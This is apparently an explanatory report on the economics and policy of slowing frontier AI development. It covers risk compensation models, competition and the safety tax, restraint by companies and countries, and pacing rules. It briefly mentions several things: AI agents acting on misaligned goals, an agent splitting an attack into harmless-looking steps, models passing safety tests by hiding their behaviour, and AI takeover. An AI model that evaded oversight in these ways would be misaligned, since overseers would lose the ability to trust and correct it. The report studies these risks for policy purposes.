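| 5 | 37% | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 10 | 37% | 61% | 37% | 50% |
| 20 | 37% | 47% | 61% | 58% |
| 100 | 37% | 39% | 90% | 79% |

Better safety technology increases the risk when the developer cares about a world without its AI. The developer now maximises (*C* + 5) × exp(−*C*/*S*), so its best choice is *C* = *S* − 5. When *S* is 5, it builds nothing and everyone is safe. Once *S* rises above 5, it starts building, which creates some risk. Early aviation was similar, in that few people died in plane crashes until planes were safe enough to carry passengers.

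Once a capability cap stops the developer from going further, the result no longer holds, because more safety improvements can then only reduce the risk. Benefits that level off have a similar but weaker effect. In the last column the benefit is 1 − exp(−*C*/10), which never exceeds 1, so the developer has less and less reason to take the extra risk. Flying became much safer for roughly this reason, since airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly once planes were fast and reliable.

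The model also assumes that the developer knows the risk. A developer that thinks safety technology is twice as good as it really is chooses *C* = 2*S*, and the chance of survival falls to exp(−2), or about 14%. Accurate tests of an AI system's dangers could therefore help even where better safety technology wouldn't.

Risk compensation can happen only if safety concerns are holding a developer back. A company that would build the most capable system it could regardless of safety can't respond to better protection by going faster. That described most AI development until recently, but by autumn 2026 some companies were delaying or withholding models for safety reasons, so a better safety technique could now lead directly to an earlier release. Developers take time to respond, so a new protection may lower the risk for a while even if they later cancel its benefit.

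### How competition affects the safety tax

The developer in that model has no rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add competition. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^*α* / performance^*θ*

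*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. Safety is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which hurts everyone.

Suppose two equal developers each have a 50% chance of winning, and one moves a fifth of the computing it uses for performance to safety. If *β* is 0.5, its performance falls to √0.8, or about 89%, of what it was, and its chance of winning falls to about 47%. Only that developer gives up some of its chance of winning for the extra safety, but its rival gets part of the benefit. Each therefore has a reason to devote less computing to safety than would be best for both.

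Cheaper computing power can make disaster less likely or more likely. If a developer buys four times as much for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 4^(*α* − *θβ*). When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, an 80% chance of safety rises to 85% if *θ* is 0.5 and falls to 74% if *θ* is 1.5. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price improves safety only when *θ* > *α*/*β*, meaning that safety gets harder quickly as AI improves. Nobody has measured *θ* for advanced AI. If Cotton-Barratt is right that the safety tax rises to a peak, *θ* would probably be high while the tax is rising.

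Evenly matched rivals tend to spend little on safety, while a developer with an overwhelming lead can spend a lot. A small lead may be the worst case, because the developer behind may cut safety to catch up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, concludes that a modest subsidy meant to help the most careful company can provoke a less careful rival into taking more risk. An enormous subsidy would work in the model, but partly because the model treats the prize for winning as fixed. A real leader might use its advantage to build something still more capable, and it would also gain the concentrated power that Carlsmith fears.

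Jensen thinks changing prices alone isn't especially promising. A discount on computing power for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be much better, because safety would then help a company compete.

### Keeping the costliest safeguards for the most dangerous tasks

A developer can also lower the safety tax by applying it to fewer tasks. Under a proposal made in 2026, companies would use very expensive safeguards only for the small share of AI tasks that could cause a catastrophe. For example, several models might check every step, or a company might use a slower agent that people had tested far more thoroughly. The added cost is

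share of tasks protected × (cost multiple − 1)

If the safeguards make a task 100 times as expensive and a company uses them on 0.1% of its tasks, its total bill rises by about 10%. If it uses them on 1% of tasks, the bill roughly doubles.

Companies already let only a few trusted employees access their bank accounts and make everyone else send a request. They could handle AI work the same way, so that changes to a critical database or to the training of a new model had to go through the expensive agents. Governments might require approved agents for the most sensitive decisions in AI development.

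The proposal depends on knowing which tasks are dangerous, which is difficult. Anthropic's testers thought their models were working in a simulation, so they might have classed those cybersecurity tests as low-risk. An agent could spread an attack over many steps that each look harmless. If a company treated all automated AI research as dangerous, it might have to protect much more than 1% of its work. The proposal makes a high safety tax practical only when dangerous tasks are a small share of the work and easy to recognise.

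### Restraint by one developer

The clearest example of voluntary restraint is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model fell slightly short on safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference (CNA, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026), so the timing was commercially awkward.

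The restraint didn't last long. By November, outsiders could test OpenAI's successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop a company from using it to build the next one.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei, the CEO, calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland estimates that such a delay slows the field by only two or three days. A company can therefore give up a good part of its lead without slowing the field much, though its own model may still be safer.

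Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company's restraint can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

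Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor bargain because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Amodei's hiring story shows that competition can sometimes reward safety. But this works for practices that attract staff or customers and require a sacrifice developers can bear, and a long delay would require a much larger one.

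Companies would lose less if they slowed down together, but competition law makes that risky. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

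Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives companies a reason to avoid private agreements. A law requiring all of them to slow down would largely remove the problem, because they wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

### Restraint by one country

So far, American law does little to control the order of AI development. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York will do the same from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its requirements cover companies with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

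These laws could reveal that a developer is going too fast, but they don't set a speed or decide which capabilities come first. Amodei wants a federal law that limits speed, and he wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, partly because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that destroys it along with everyone else.

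The usual objection to one country slowing down is that another will overtake it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that although the American lead in research is only a few months, the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. The American company could match the Chinese company's computing power for research with about 29% of its own and use the rest for customers, safety and security.

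Parrack adds that racing also causes setbacks. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release, and it has told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid enough of these setbacks that developers would lose little time overall.

This argument is weaker if China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, and it fails if spies can steal the best American models. Parrack therefore wants to use part of the time to improve security. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that an American slowdown would also slow China, because the models Chinese companies copy and steal would be less advanced.

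Chinese open-weight models limit what American restraint can achieve. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the Glasswing partners' head start after about seven months. If the gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI found on hacking tests holds more generally, a model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra might become available for anyone to download between about January and April 2027. OpenAI could have fixed its own model by then, but it couldn't control how people used the downloadable one.

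Chip controls are the main way for the United States to lengthen that gap. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Overseas data centres had let those companies use such chips without importing them. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot would expect to wait a year or more between major releases, twice its current interval, if it lost this access completely.

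Amodei wants Congress to go further and pass three bills, which Mowshowitz identifies as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Longer gaps between open-weight releases would give defenders more time to install protections. But in Jensen and colleagues' model, a rival only slightly behind has the strongest reason to cut safety. Chip controls could make that problem worse unless they left China far behind or the two countries also agreed on limits.

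### What pacing rules would require

Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects American politicians to slow AI down eventually, even without a deal with China. He worries that if nobody has worked out a good method by then, politicians will choose a crude one, such as closing one or two laboratories or banning new models. He distinguishes three kinds of rule for slowing AI and thinks practical problems make most versions of them almost unworkable today.

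Input limits restrict the resources that go into improving AI. They are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In its illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. A limit would cut the share for improving AI to 19% and raise the share for customers to 51%, so the company could still earn money from its chips.

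They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI research by a year. They think this delay probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to arrange something more lasting. The auditor would also have to judge what counts as capability research. A company could call an experiment safety research even if it expected the work to produce a more capable model, and the label would be hard to disprove because each kind of research can advance the other.

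Leicht's safety gates would require developers to meet a standard before going further. Regulators would need a standard precise enough to enforce and a test that a model couldn't pass by hiding its behaviour. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements, given how poorly people can assess the risks today. He still wants governments to have the power to block a model, because he trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the public's interests against their own.

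Speed limits cap how much progress developers can make in a given time, so regulators have to measure progress. A limit on perplexity would be concrete, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could game it. They suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness, since a company might split one large advance into several small ones that each escaped the rule.

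Leicht would use the three kinds of rule in sequence. He also thinks quarterly reports would be too slow for oversight, because so much could happen between two reports in 2027. Regulators would need people inside the companies or continuous access to their records. Even evaluators working inside a company might be unable to keep up if AI systems were rapidly building their successors.

### Restraint by several countries

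Parrack's argument suggests that the United States has room to slow down for a while, but Lifland expects alignment to take longer than any American lead would last. A slowdown shared with China could last longer, because neither country would be giving its lead to the other.

Governments have taken only small steps towards a safer order of development. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. A hotline might stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

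IFP recommends that the American and Chinese governments use their AI talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to verify that both follow them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the verification technology together. The AI Futures Project considers many of its ideas for pacing AI development domestically promising for an international agreement too, so the United States could start by trying them at home. If American auditors learned to verify how companies use their chips, Chinese officials could examine a tested method before deciding whether to accept it.
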